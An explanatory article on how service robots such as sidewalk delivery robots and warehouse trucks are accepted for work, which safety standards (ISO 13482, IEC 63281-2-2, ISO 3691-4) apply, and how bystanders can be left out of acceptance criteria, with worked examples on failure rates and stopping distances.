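# Acceptance criteria for service robots and the safety of bystanders

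## What an acceptance test decides and who counts as a bystander

The International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary, ISO 8373, defines a service robot roughly as a robot that does useful work for people or equipment, at home or on the job (ISO, 2021). A draft revision lists handling items, surveillance, cleaning and transporting people among the tasks (ISO, 2025). Read literally, the definition covers a machine that brings shelves to a warehouse worker, a delivery robot on a sidewalk and a self-driving car, though the three fall under different safety standards.

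An acceptance criterion is a stated condition that a service robot must meet before a buyer, an operator or a public authority allows it to start work. An acceptance test is the trial or review that checks the robot against those criteria. Many criteria concern the job and the customer who wants it done, but accepting a robot also affects the people it works among, who never asked for it.

In a hypothetical trial, a city lets a 50 kg sidewalk delivery robot attempt 1,000 deliveries. The only requirement for passing is that at least 95% of the parcels arrive. The robot delivers 980 and injures nobody. The company behind it now wants to run 50 of these robots, each making 20 trips a day. That is 1,000 trips a day, as many as in the whole trial, and 365,000 a year.

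### Hazard, risk and pass mark

A draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on designing safe machinery, defines the basic safety terms (ISO, 2025). Harm is physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. The invented 50 kg robot is a hazard when it is moving, and it can also be one when it stands still across a dark sidewalk. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A robot that often grazes ankles and a robot that very occasionally breaks a hip both pose a risk, and somebody has to weigh these risks against each other.

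Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. The draft distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has added more. The maker of a sidewalk robot can cap its speed and pad its front, but usually only the operator can keep it away from a school gate when school lets out. A pedestrian faces the risk that remains after both have acted, which a test of the machine alone cannot measure.

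ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles with automated functions, reserves the term "acceptance criterion" for a criterion that represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk (ISO, 2022). A target such as "95% of parcels delivered" does not meet that definition. Buyers of industrial automation use the term more broadly, to cover output, quality, paperwork and safety. The broader sense makes it possible to compare a warehouse contract with a city permit, but it also means that a robot that "met its acceptance criteria" may have a great deal of safety evidence behind it, or none.

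A validation target is the measured result that counts as evidence that the robot meets a criterion. Combining two of ISO's examples, a developer might derive a reasonable accident rate from traffic statistics as the criterion, such as one accident per so many kilometres, and use an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour as the target. The invented city has a target for parcels (950 out of 1,000) but none for injuries. There were no injuries, but nobody had said beforehand how many, in how many trips, would have meant failure.

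Whether a risk is unreasonable is only partly an engineering question. ISO 21448 defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", and the draft of ISO 12100 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society. Engineers can estimate how often a robot will knock someone over, but deciding how often is too often is a value judgement, so it matters who helps write the criterion.

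### Five decisions that people call acceptance

In industry, an acceptance test usually involves only a few parties. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62381 (IEC, 2024) covers acceptance tests for automation in chemical works, paper mills and similar plants. It is meant to let the owner, the buyer and the vendor agree on who tests what. A factory acceptance test typically takes place at the vendor's premises and shows that the system matches its specification. A site acceptance test takes place where the system will run and shows that the installation matches the specifications, codes and instructions that apply there.

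The same two tests are common for robots. DBR77's *How to Set Acceptance Criteria, FAT and SAT for Automation*, a guide from an online marketplace for automation projects, advises buyers to write the criteria before placing the order. Each criterion should state what is measured, the target, the test conditions and the evidence. The heads of engineering, quality, maintenance, safety and production usually sign. An open item that affects safety blocks acceptance until the supplier fixes it, and the guide recommends linking the acceptance steps to payments. The guide is sales material and isn't evidence of how many plants follow its advice, but it does show that the signature settles a commercial question between two companies. The head of safety is likely to be the only signatory who speaks for bystanders.

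According to Automation World's *Moving Beyond Checklists to Evidence-Based Commissioning of Manufacturing Startups*, a factory test shows only that equipment performs its specified functions under the conditions available at the supplier's facility. A line can pass this test and still be unready for production when it reaches the plant. The article is about production lines, where the missing conditions are other machines, software and staff. For a sidewalk robot, they would include dogs, prams, people looking at their phones and other passers-by.

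Certification is separate from acceptance testing. A certification body compares a product with a published standard, such as ISO 13482 for the safety of service robots, and attests that the product conforms. The organisations that write standards need not certify products themselves. IEC, for example, leaves all certification to independent bodies. A certificate covers only what the standard requires. If the standard has no requirement about people walking past, a robot can conform fully, but its certificate is not evidence that it is safe for them.

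A government permit allows a robot into a public space, and the authority can attach conditions on place, time, speed and weather. A sensible permit stays within the conditions the robot is designed to work in, which engineers call its operational design domain. Of the people who accept robots, the official who grants a permit is the most clearly accountable to those on the sidewalk. Even so, the official may not ask about them, as in the invented city, where the official asked about parcels instead.

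The last kind of acceptance happens when a company's managers decide that the evidence is good enough to release the robot. Part of a clause in ISO 21448 covers the recommendation for release. The standard deals with machines that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, a type of danger that ordinary fault-finding misses. One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway, even though every part works as built. A release review that only checked the components for faults would miss this problem.

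A single robot might go through all five of these decisions, and a company could truthfully announce after any one of them that its robot had been accepted. It is therefore useful to ask who accepted the robot and which list of criteria they used.

### Who is a bystander?

A bystander is a person the robot can harm who is not operating it, riding in it or being served by it. The term has no settled official definition. The general terms in ISO's draft of ISO 8373 define the operator, the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot, but not the bystander. "Human–robot interaction" is defined as an exchange through a user interface to perform a task, so a pedestrian who steps off the kerb to let a delivery robot pass has not interacted with it in this sense.

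Researchers have had to choose their own terms for bystanders. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, of the Swiss university EPFL, use "pedestrians", "bystanders" and "passers-by" loosely for laypeople of any age and condition who are near a mobile service robot. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), a comparison of Germany and Japan, uses "incidentally copresent persons" for people who happen to share a space with a robot, and notes that research on how people respond to robots has concentrated instead on active users.

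The draft of ISO 12100 tells designers to take account of "other persons" whose exposure to a machine is reasonably foreseeable, and groups them by what they are likely to know. Operators of neighbouring machines probably understand the hazard. Office staff may not, but they know the site's rules and routes. Visitors and members of the public, including children, probably know neither. The draft also lists the groups that had a chance to take part in writing it: manufacturers, regulators and other safety bodies, employers, employees, service providers and consumers. It does not list bystanders separately, so regulators presumably represent them.

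One case that tests the definition is a warehouse picker, who collects goods for orders while mobile robots drive around her. When a robot stops at her station and she takes an item from its shelf, it is serving her, so she is not a bystander. When a second robot passes behind her on its way to a colleague, she is a bystander to that robot. Her role can change several times a minute. She may have been trained and may have accepted the robots as part of the job. Both would affect how much risk is reasonable and what protection will work, but neither would make her a user of the robot behind her. The general public is normally absent from a warehouse. ISO (2026), in the scope of a planned standard on robot safety, describes an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, whereas service robots may operate around people of any age or ability.

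A customer's child can change from bystander to recipient during a delivery. If a father orders groceries and his four-year-old runs out to meet the robot, he is the recipient and she is a bystander, even though the robot has come to her house. She has ordered nothing, read no instructions and clearly belongs in ISO's least informed group. If her father sends her to lift the lid and fetch the milk, she briefly becomes a recipient. Criteria that protect recipients should therefore cover children as young as four.

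The definition of a bystander includes people the robot can harm without touching them. If a robot stops suddenly at a crossing and a cyclist swerves and falls, the cyclist counts as a bystander even though the two never touched. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a reported 42 years of combined experience with such deployments, notes that a robot's sudden stops can startle passers-by into evasive moves.

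The bus passenger is the hardest case. A robot rolls into the road, the bus driver brakes, and a man standing in the aisle falls and breaks his wrist. He may never have seen the robot. He is a bystander because he was not riding the robot and nobody had sent it to him, and the same is true of the driver. Their status is arguable under the looser definition, which depends on sharing the robot's vicinity. In practice, the robot's log may contain no collision or contact, perhaps only a short pause followed by a successful delivery. The definition of harm limits which consequences count, and it excludes passengers who merely arrived late, since they suffered no injury.

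### Three ways to leave bystanders out

Harm to these people can go missing from an acceptance decision at different points, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The simplest way for an acceptance test to overlook bystander safety is to have no criterion for it. In the invented city, the only criterion was parcels delivered. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, an article about the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, argues that the edition lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians* argues more broadly that safety requirements focus mostly on the end users of robots and often do not address pedestrians. It also proposes finding the points where a robot and a person would collide, estimating the injuries, and changing the robot's design or control accordingly. A criterion can therefore be missing even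 when people know how to write one.

In other cases the criterion exists but nobody tests it. A contract may require the robot to give way to pedestrians, while the trial takes place in a fenced yard with no pedestrians, or with one adult dummy standing upright. Such gaps are easier to miss when the work is split between documents. IEC 62381 reasonably leaves the validation of safety systems to another standard, but a manager who sees a signed acceptance certificate could easily assume that this validation has been done too. For data connections, DBR77 recommends that the record mark anything simulated in the factory test as simulated, and that the site test repeat it for real. The same practice could apply to people. A trial without accidents is a poor substitute, because ISO's draft of ISO 12100 tells designers not to presume a low risk from a lack of accidents.

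The remaining way is harder to spot because the test does count harm to bystanders, but adds it to other kinds of failure. Suppose the city had allowed ten "incidents" per 1,000 trips, and an incident could be a flat battery, a wheel stuck in a drain or a toddler knocked over. A robot that ran out of battery nine times and knocked over one toddler in 1,000 trips would pass. Automation World warns of a similar problem in factories, where a line that managers describe as "92 percent ready" may be unable to perform its most important function.

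Totals that count only injuries can also hide increased harm to bystanders. Suppose human drivers injure ten people over some distance, eight inside vehicles and two on foot. Driverless cars covering the same distance injure seven, three inside and four on foot (these numbers are also invented). Total injuries have fallen by 30%, but pedestrian injuries have doubled. A criterion of one accident per so many kilometres, like the one in ISO 21448's example, would not reveal this unless someone separated pedestrian injuries from the rest. Nothing in the standard prevents that. ISO notes that a single criterion may need more than one validation target, and a developer could set a separate target for pedestrians.

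## Which safety standard applies, and what ISO 13482 asks for

Whether a robot has to meet any criterion about bystanders depends first on which safety standard covers it. ISO 13482 is the obvious candidate for service robots, but checking whether it applies takes some care, because it has two versions and many of the robots that meet strangers outdoors fall under other standards, some of them unfinished.

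### Two editions of ISO 13482

The current edition of ISO 13482, from 2014, covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry things around the home; physical assistant robots, such as powered leg braces; and robots that carry a person. All of these have a user close by, who is sometimes strapped in.

The second edition deals with personal and professional service robots, so it would cover a robot hotel porter or museum guide. According to the public draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the committee removed the clauses on person carriers, expanded those on wearable robots, and added material on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. The wider scope could matter a good deal. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that shipments of professional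 service robots reached almost 250,000 in 2025, 117,500 of them for transport and logistics. The second edition would cover only some of these, since it excludes many warehouse machines.

The revision has been slow. DIN's *Robotics*, the German standards body's project entry, dates its start to November 2021. National bodies voted on the draft in autumn 2024. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* reached the final-draft stage in July 2025, and ISO still listed it as in the approval phase in June 2026. There was no clear sign of publication by late November 2026. BSI's *AMT/10*, the page of the British robotics committee, did not include the 2014 edition among its five withdrawn standards. Since a new edition normally leads to the withdrawal of the old one, this is good evidence that the new edition had not been published, but it is not proof, because a national list can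 lag behind ISO.

Some companies already refer to the new text. Intertek, a testing and certification company, calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. A buyer who sees that label on a certificate should ask which text the laboratory used.

### Matching a robot to its standard

The 2024 draft does not apply to robots travelling faster than 20 km/h, to driverless industrial trucks covered by ISO 3691-4:2023, or to autonomous cargo transporters covered by IEC 63281-2-2. It also excludes toys, flying and water-borne robots, industrial robots, medical devices, military and public-force robots, and cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards.

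The draft also has no requirements for service robots taking part in road traffic or for robots transporting people. Unlike the exclusions, these gaps don't necessarily put a robot outside the standard. A robot that travels at 25 km/h is excluded, but a slow robot that crosses a street may still hold a valid certificate, even though the certificate doesn't cover the crossing.

The sidewalk robot from the invented city weighs 50 kg. Suppose its top speed is 6 km/h, a brisk walk. That is well under the speed limit, but the robot carries parcels without a driver, which makes it an autonomous cargo transporter. IEC's *E-transporters* (2025), the draft of IEC 63281-2-2, covers electric machines of this kind on public roads and in places open to the public, such as shopping malls and airports. So this robot would fall under the IEC standard instead of the second edition of ISO 13482.

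A small change in the robot could reverse that. The IEC draft covers only transporters that a user loads and unloads. If the company adds an arm that sets the parcel on the doorstep, the robot seems to fall outside the IEC standard. It then presumably comes back under ISO 13482, which excludes transporters only if the IEC standard covers them. ISO 13482 has no requirements for a robot rolling off the kerb, although the danger to a cyclist in the street is much the same with or without the arm.

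The draft of ISO 13482 covers robots with multiple intended uses when one of those uses falls within its scope. The standard therefore applies to a robot that delivers parcels in the morning and guides visitors round a hospital in the afternoon.

The robot without an arm does not yet have a finished standard of its own. IEC's *E-Transporters* project page shows that the draft was approved for the final-draft stage in May 2025 but had not been published by April 2026. The draft lists the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 among the documents whose content forms part of its own requirements. IEC's *E-Transporters* (2024), a published standard in the same family, gives methods for testing the mobility of cargo transporters but expressly contains no safety requirements.

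Warehouse robots mostly fall under ISO 3691-4, which includes tests of whether a truck detects a person in its path. The United States also has the R15.08 series for industrial mobile robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the last part, on the duties of companies that use the robots, came out in September 2026. Driverless cars are too fast for ISO 13482 and also carry people in traffic. Their developers use ISO 21448 and UL 4600, the second of which calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given use.

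| Robot | Governing standard | Treatment of bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care robot in a home | ISO 13482:2014 | Written mainly around the robot's user |
| Hotel porter or museum guide | Second edition of ISO 13482, once published | Clauses on collisions and on people's awareness of the robot; no entry defining "bystander" |
| Sidewalk delivery robot | IEC 63281-2-2, once published | A criterion for collisions with people; sound warnings for "third parties" |
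| Warehouse transport robot | ISO 3691-4; R15.08 in the US | Detection of people in the robot's path, on sites that normally keep the public out |
| Driverless car | ISO 21448 and UL 4600, among others | No unreasonable risk; a separate target for pedestrians is possible but optional under ISO 21448 |

UL 3300 and ISO 4448 also come up often. UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Intertek presents it alongside ISO 13482 for companies that sell both in North America and in markets that use the ISO standard. ISO 4448 comes from ISO's committee on transport systems and covers mobile robots in public areas. Its first part, published in 2024, is a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements.

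The third is ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is meant to hold safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. It was still a working draft in April 2026, so nobody can certify a robot against it. Its planned scope leaves out robots that ISO 13482 already covers. If the two did overlap, ISO 13482 would take precedence because it is a type-C standard, meaning one for a particular kind of machine, and type-C standards override more general ones.

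### What the second edition covers

ISO sells the full text of its standards, but anyone can read the draft's table of contents, scope and first definitions for free. These sections show which dangers the committee considered, but not how strict the criteria for passing are.

The part on robot motion covers collisions separately from physical contact during human–robot interaction. A nurse who takes a tray from a robot expects that they may touch, but a visitor in the corridor doesn't expect the same robot to hit him from behind. The clause on collisions is the natural place to look for the visitor's protection. The draft also defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits, whether or not the person being touched permits it.

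A further clause covers the robot's autonomous decisions and actions, such as mistaking a crouching child for a suitcase and trying to push past. Another covers people's awareness of the robot, because pedestrians can't move out of the way of a quiet machine if they don't notice it coming from behind. The control system requirements include object sensing, which the robot needs for most attempts to avoid a person.

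For many of these hazards, the draft lists possible measures in a fixed order taken from ISO 12100. Designers begin with inherently safe design. They might round off the 50 kg robot's corners and choose a motor that cannot push it past walking pace. These measures work even if every sensor fails. Safeguards come next, such as a scanner that triggers the brakes. A scanner protects a child only if it detects her in time and the brakes then work. Information for use comes last because it depends on somebody reading and acting on it.

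This order matters more for bystanders than for users, since the last step, providing information, hardly reaches them. The draft's clause on information covers markings, the user manual and the service manual. A pedestrian might notice a warning sticker, unless they are blind, but will never open the manual. If a manufacturer deals with a risk by writing "keep children away" in the manual, children depend on the operator for protection, and the operator may have 50 robots out at once.

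### How reliable a safeguard has to be

Because safeguards can fail, the draft also sets requirements for their reliability. Engineers consider how severe the harm could be, how probable it is and whether the person could avoid it. The greater the risk, the more reliable the safety function must be. A binding annex contains the performance requirements, and another gives a worked example.

The draft follows the approach of two older standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. A chart in ISO 13849-1 illustrates this approach, though the draft's own annex may differ in detail. The chart leads to one of five performance levels, a to e, each with a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. If an injury could be serious and people are often exposed to the danger, the chart gives level d when they have a fair chance of getting out of the way and level e when they have almost none.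 The probability must be below one in a million per hour at level d and below one in ten million per hour at level e.

Those numbers look tiny for one robot. But the fleet planned for the invented city would make 1,000 trips a day. If a trip takes half an hour, that is 500 hours of driving a day, or 182,500 hours a year. Just inside the limit for level d, the expected number of dangerous failures is

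182,500 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.18 per year,

or about one in five and a half years. For level e it would be one in about 55 years. A dangerous failure means that the safety function may not work when needed, for instance that the robot can't brake for an obstacle. It injures someone only if a person is in the way at the time.

The required reliability of the braking function therefore depends heavily on whom the engineer has in mind when judging whether people can avoid the robot. A healthy adult who sees it coming at 6 km/h can step aside, but a toddler, a man on crutches or a woman looking into a shop window may not. An engineer who considers only the healthy adult could specify a braking function ten times less reliable than the others need, and the paperwork would still appear to be in order.

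The draft comes close to this point in a footnote on the standards for people's approach speeds and for ergonomic design, which requires designers to consider whether the data suit the "intended users of the robot, especially for elderly people and children". But an elderly man on the sidewalk is not an intended user, so a designer could follow the footnote exactly without considering him.

The IEC draft for delivery robots is more explicit about people who aren't part of the delivery. Its contents include a criterion for collisions with humans, a chart that sorts injury levels by the speed and mass of the part that hits the person, and a table that ties the required reliability to kinetic energy. The introduction mentions transporters that run at up to 30 km/h and some that go faster. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so the 50 kg robot would carry about 1,740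 joules at 30 km/h, 25 times the roughly 69 joules it carries at 6 km/h. The draft also has a clause on sound warnings for users and "third parties", which would include most bystanders.

### Who chooses the tests

Most hazard clauses in the ISO draft end with verification and validation, which also have their own clause. Verification checks that the robot meets its specification, and validation checks that it is suitable for its intended use. Both require someone to decide what to test.

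ISO published a companion report on test methods for the 2014 edition. According to its summary in iTeh's *ISO/TC 299*, a catalogue of the robotics committee's publications, the manufacturer uses a risk assessment to determine the required tests and their parameters. This makes sense because a bedside assistant and a robot that carries laundry through a care home need different tests. But the tests then depend heavily on which risks the manufacturer thinks of. If the risk assessment considers only residents and staff, the tests may not cover a visiting four-year-old.

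ISO's robotics committee is developing more specific tests. Its work programme in June 2026 included a draft called "Travelling around humans", part of a series on the performance of service robots. The committee has also published a standard on safety management for organisations that provide services with robots. This standard covers operators, whom ISO 13482 deliberately leaves out by placing its requirements on the manufacturer and the supplier.

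### When a voluntary standard acquires legal force

All these standards are voluntary. ISO cannot make a company follow ISO 13482, and ignoring it is not an offence in itself. The standard becomes binding if a buyer writes it into a contract, a city makes it a condition of a permit, or a legislature requires it.

European Union machinery law is less direct. It sets general health and safety requirements, and standards supply the technical detail. When the European Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows that standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. A manufacturer may comply in another way, but must then show that the machine meets those requirements without the help of this presumption.

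An ISO standard must therefore go through a few more steps before it has this effect. NSAI (2025), the Irish standards body, expects ISO's robot standards to become European Standards and to be harmonised with EU machinery law where applicable. For industrial robots, this took some 19 months. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* reports that ISO published the new standards in February 2025 and that the references followed on 7 September 2026. The draft of ISO 13482 has annexes that link it to both the old and the new EU machinery law, but an annex in a draft does not give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity.

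The new Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces Directive 2006/42/EC from 20 January 2027. Some older documents give 14 January, which the EU later corrected. Machines placed on the market before the changeover must comply with the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025), so two robots of the same model on the same street could fall under different laws.

A delivery robot's main protection for pedestrians is often a vision system that uses artificial intelligence to detect people. The technical rules for such systems may be the most important part of the machinery regulation for bystanders, but they are also the furthest from complete. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes how an amendment in July 2026 moved these rules out of the EU's AI Act and into the machinery law. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the regulation, a year and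 a half after it starts to apply. In the meantime, the regulation's general safety requirements still hold, and manufacturers may rely on suitable standards written for the AI Act.

A standard can also matter in court before it has any official status. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and also to consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability. If a robot without a warning sound injured a pedestrian, the pedestrian's lawyer might well ask why the company had left out something an international draft already covered. It is hard to predict how much weight a court would give a draft.

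The presumption of conformity extends only to what the standard covers. EU machinery law protects any "exposed person", meaning anyone, including a bystander, who is wholly or partly in a machine's danger zone. ISO 13482, however, does not cover road traffic. Even if the second edition were harmonised, a manufacturer whose robot crosses streets would have to show by other means that the crossing was safe.

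### Does ISO 13482 leave bystanders out?

*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* makes this criticism of the 2014 edition, and it has some force, since the whole document is about robots that care for a user. But a robot that stops for its owner will usually stop for a neighbour too, because its scanner doesn't distinguish between them. Even so, a safeguard designed around people who know the robot may be too weak for people who don't. For example, a visitor won't expect the robot to turn sharply at the kitchen door, as its owner does after a week of living with it.

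The criticism is too sweeping when applied to the second edition. The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety", with no restriction to users, and it defines contact as zero distance between the robot and an object, "including human". The clause on awareness of robots also makes most sense for people who aren't expecting one. However, the draft's list of terms has no entry for "bystander". A requirement can protect bystanders without naming them, but a manufacturer may overlook them more easily if it never has to name them.

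The larger gap is in the scope. The second edition could protect a visitor in a hotel corridor quite well, but it excludes driverless cars and most sidewalk delivery robots, the machines that meet the most strangers. The exclusion is reasonable because other standards cover these machines or soon will. But a city official who receives an ISO 13482 certificate should ask for the risk assessment behind it, check whether that assessment considers small children and blind pedestrians, and ask for separate evidence about every street the robot will cross.

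## How warehouse robots are accepted

Warehouses keep most strangers out, and companies have run driverless trucks in them long enough for detailed acceptance rules to develop. The VDI, Germany's association of engineers, issued such rules in 2004 and replaced them in 2013 with VDI 2710 Part 5, *Acceptance specification for automated guided vehicles (AGVS)*. Under this guideline, acceptance is meant to verify that the supplier has fulfilled the contract without defects and complied with the law. Acceptance therefore covers the safety of people walking among the trucks if the law or the contract requires it.

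### From the order to the signature

Suppose a warehouse orders 40 driverless trucks to carry shelves to its pickers. The contract requires 600 deliveries an hour and 98% availability, meaning the trucks must be ready for work 98% of the time.

The VDI guideline starts with the contract because vague orders cause problems until final acceptance. A buyer who wants the trucks to slow down outside the canteen should say so before ordering. At the factory test, the supplier typically shows that a truck drives, lifts, steers and brakes as specified. Installation then adds what the factory lacked, such as conveyors, fire doors and the warehouse's own software.

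VDI's bilingual *Abnahmeregeln für Fahrerlose Transportsysteme (FTS)* sets out the remaining steps. Engineers check that everything has arrived, test the subsystems, measure cycle times and speeds, and test the connections to other systems. A test run of the whole installation follows, then a performance test and proof of availability. Once the parties have calculated the throughput, they can complete the acceptance report.

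The criteria are mostly about output. DIN Media, which sells the guideline, says the guideline's report forms and checklists cover cycle times, speed, availability and capacity. Pick accuracy isn't on that list, presumably because these trucks carry goods and people do the picking. A buyer of a robot arm would add it. A truck could hit a picker's heel without changing any of these figures.

The guideline covers safety devices in about one page, under their own heading in the infrastructure section, and proof of availability in about four. Page counts are a crude measure, and the check of legal compliance also covers safety, but that check relies on rules outside the guideline.

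A careless definition of availability in the contract can put pedestrians at risk. Suppose each truck stops for people ten times an hour, for six seconds each time. That is one minute an hour, or 1.7% of the working time. If those stops count as downtime, they use up most of the 2% that the contract allows, and the supplier has a reason to make the trucks less cautious. The contract should exclude these stops from downtime.

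Employers also have to check the workplace, and *Checkliste Fahrerlose Transportsysteme (FTS)*, from Austria's accident insurer AUVA, is designed for this. A manager marks "fulfilled" or "not fulfilled" for questions such as whether the laser scanners are undamaged, the brakes and warning devices work, and the truck has working emergency stops. These questions are useful, but an undamaged scanner can still be pointed the wrong way. The buyer needs the safety standard to find out how a truck should behave when somebody is in front of it.

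### Zones, clearances and speed limits

That standard is ISO 3691-4, now in its 2023 edition. The EU harmonised it with the Machinery Directive in May 2024, according to the Belgian research centre Sirris, so a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to conform to the directive. The standard is being revised, and DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026) contains the June 2026 draft, so a contract should name the edition.

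ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) covers the areas where trucks operate as well as the trucks themselves. An operating zone is the defined area in which a truck operates. An operating hazard zone is a part of it where a person can be exposed to a hazard, for example because there is little clearance. A restricted zone is enclosed to keep out unauthorised people, and a confined zone to keep out everybody. A binding annex sets out the requirements for preparing these zones.

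How fast a truck may go depends on the space around it and on whether its system for detecting people is on. Two guides to the 2020 edition, TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* and Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), give these limits:

| Clearance from fixed structures | Detection of people | Zone | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 mm on both sides and ahead | On | Operating | The truck's rated speed |
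| More than 500 mm on both sides and ahead | Muted | Operating hazard | 0.3 m/s |
| 100 to 500 mm on the wall side | On | Operating hazard | 1.2 m/s |

Half a metre is roughly enough for an adult to stand against a wall while a truck passes. With less room the truck could crush someone, so it has to slow down. Muting means temporarily switching off detection, usually so the truck can drive right up to something the scanner would treat as an obstacle, such as a loading station. At 0.3 m/s the truck moves slower than a person strolling, and the floor needs markings or extra warnings. The 2023 edition also sets conditions for higher speeds in restricted zones. Pilz notes that the company must analyse the hazards there in detail and add protective measures.

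The standard sets a minimum reliability for each safety function, of which TÜV Rheinland counts 27. Person detection, braking and the emergency stop all need performance level d, the second strictest of the five. Overspeed detection needs level c. Load handling needs only level b, although Pilz warns that the risk assessment may often require a higher level.

EN 1525, the European standard that companies used before 2020, required only that a detection system generate a signal that would enable the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a person. As TÜV Rheinland points out, an assessor must now examine the scanner and the brakes together.

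But the requirement covers only a person who is standing still. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2023) quotes the clause from the 2020 edition, which excludes "a person stepping into the truck path or moving toward it". This is a large exception in a building where people walk about all day. It is deliberate, because no truck can stop instantly and a standard that required this would be impossible to meet.

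The standard also doesn't cover the additional hazards of trucks intended for public zones, which it defines as spaces open to people without specific training, instruction or awareness. For those trucks, ISO refers to ISO 13482:2014. So a do-it-yourself store that wants to run its warehouse trucks among customers can't simply reuse the warehouse certificate.

### What the test bodies resemble

Testers check whether a truck detects people by putting cylinders in its path. The 2023 edition uses two, one for a standing person and one for a person lying down. The traditional sizes, which EN 1525 shared with the American standard B56.5, are 70 mm across and 400 mm high for the upright cylinder, and 200 mm across and 600 mm long for the horizontal one. EN 1525 also limited how hard a truck's bumper could press before it triggered a stop, to 250 newtons on the upright cylinder and 750 on the horizontal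 one.

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck et al., 2026) reports that the test cylinders in ISO 3691-4 reflect only 2% to 6% of the light that falls on them. This makes them about as hard for a laser scanner to detect as very dark trousers. The upright cylinder is also thinner than most adults' calves. The test is therefore a fairly demanding check that a robot can detect a healthy adult standing in an aisle.

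The test with two cylinders is less demanding for people and postures that the cylinders don't represent. A small child's leg can be thinner than 70 mm, as can the outstretched arm of a man who has fallen. A picker who bends down from behind a rack may put her head and shoulders in the truck's path while her feet stay outside it. If the scanner looks along a plane 10 cm above the floor, as in some of the experiments behind the American tests, it can miss her. Someone on a stepladder presents two thin metal legs to the scanner, and a wheelchair user presents wheels and footrests. The cylinders also don't reproduce the movement of a person walking.

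Bostelman, Hong and Eastman report in *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles* that the American committee behind B56.5 discussed adding a human-shaped test piece to the three it already had. Memmesheimer and colleagues, whose safety experts adapted industrial test procedures for robots in a park, a pedestrian underpass and a library, point out that the industrial tests are based on a healthy working adult who has been told about the risks, and cover harm to one person at a time, not to a group.

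ASTM, the American standards organisation, has a committee called F45 that writes performance tests for driverless industrial vehicles. NIST's *Standards*, a list kept by the US measurement institute, includes tests of navigation and obstacle detection. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* covers the case where someone suddenly appears in front of a truck, with a 70 mm cylinder standing in for the person. Testers push the cylinder on a small cart, or swing it on a rope, into the zone where the truck can no longer stop in time. A camera films the truck against a grid on the floor, at half its rated speed and then at full speed. The test measures how much kinetic energy the truck has lost by the time it hits the cylinder.

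This braking test is optional and doesn't replace the required safety tests. It is useful to buyers because anyone with a camera can run it, whereas the truck's internal logs may be available only to the manufacturer. A buyer who wants 95% confidence that the truck brakes at least nine times in ten needs 29 successful runs in a row, because a truck that braked only 90% of the time would do that less than 5% of the time. This is a sensible check that the function works, but a truck that failed to brake for one person in fifteen would still pass about 14% of the time.

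### How far a truck travels before it stops

The stopping distance has two parts: the distance the truck covers before the brakes bite, and the distance it covers while braking. Suppose one of the 40 trucks travels at 2 m/s, a fast walk, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1 m/s every second. These are assumed values. A buyer would use measured ones. The truck stops after

2 × 0.3 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 metres.

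If the scanner triggers the brakes at 3 metres, the truck stops 40 cm short of a picker who is standing still. If she steps out from behind a rack when the truck is only 1 metre away, it travels 0.6 metres before it starts braking and hits her at about 1.8 m/s, nearly its full speed. Loaded to 500 kg, it still has 800 of its original 1,000 joules of kinetic energy at impact, even though it has met every requirement of the standard.

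To stop within that metre, the truck would have to pass the rack at no more than about 1.1 m/s. Nobody at the factory can calculate this limit without knowing where the racks will stand. Pilz lists corners among the danger spots that the site assessment has to cover, along with objects the scanner can't detect and floors that weaken the brakes. A stopping test on the supplier's clean concrete would not show the effect of a dusty floor. If dust halved this truck's braking, it would need 4.6 metres to stop and would hit even the picker who was standing still.

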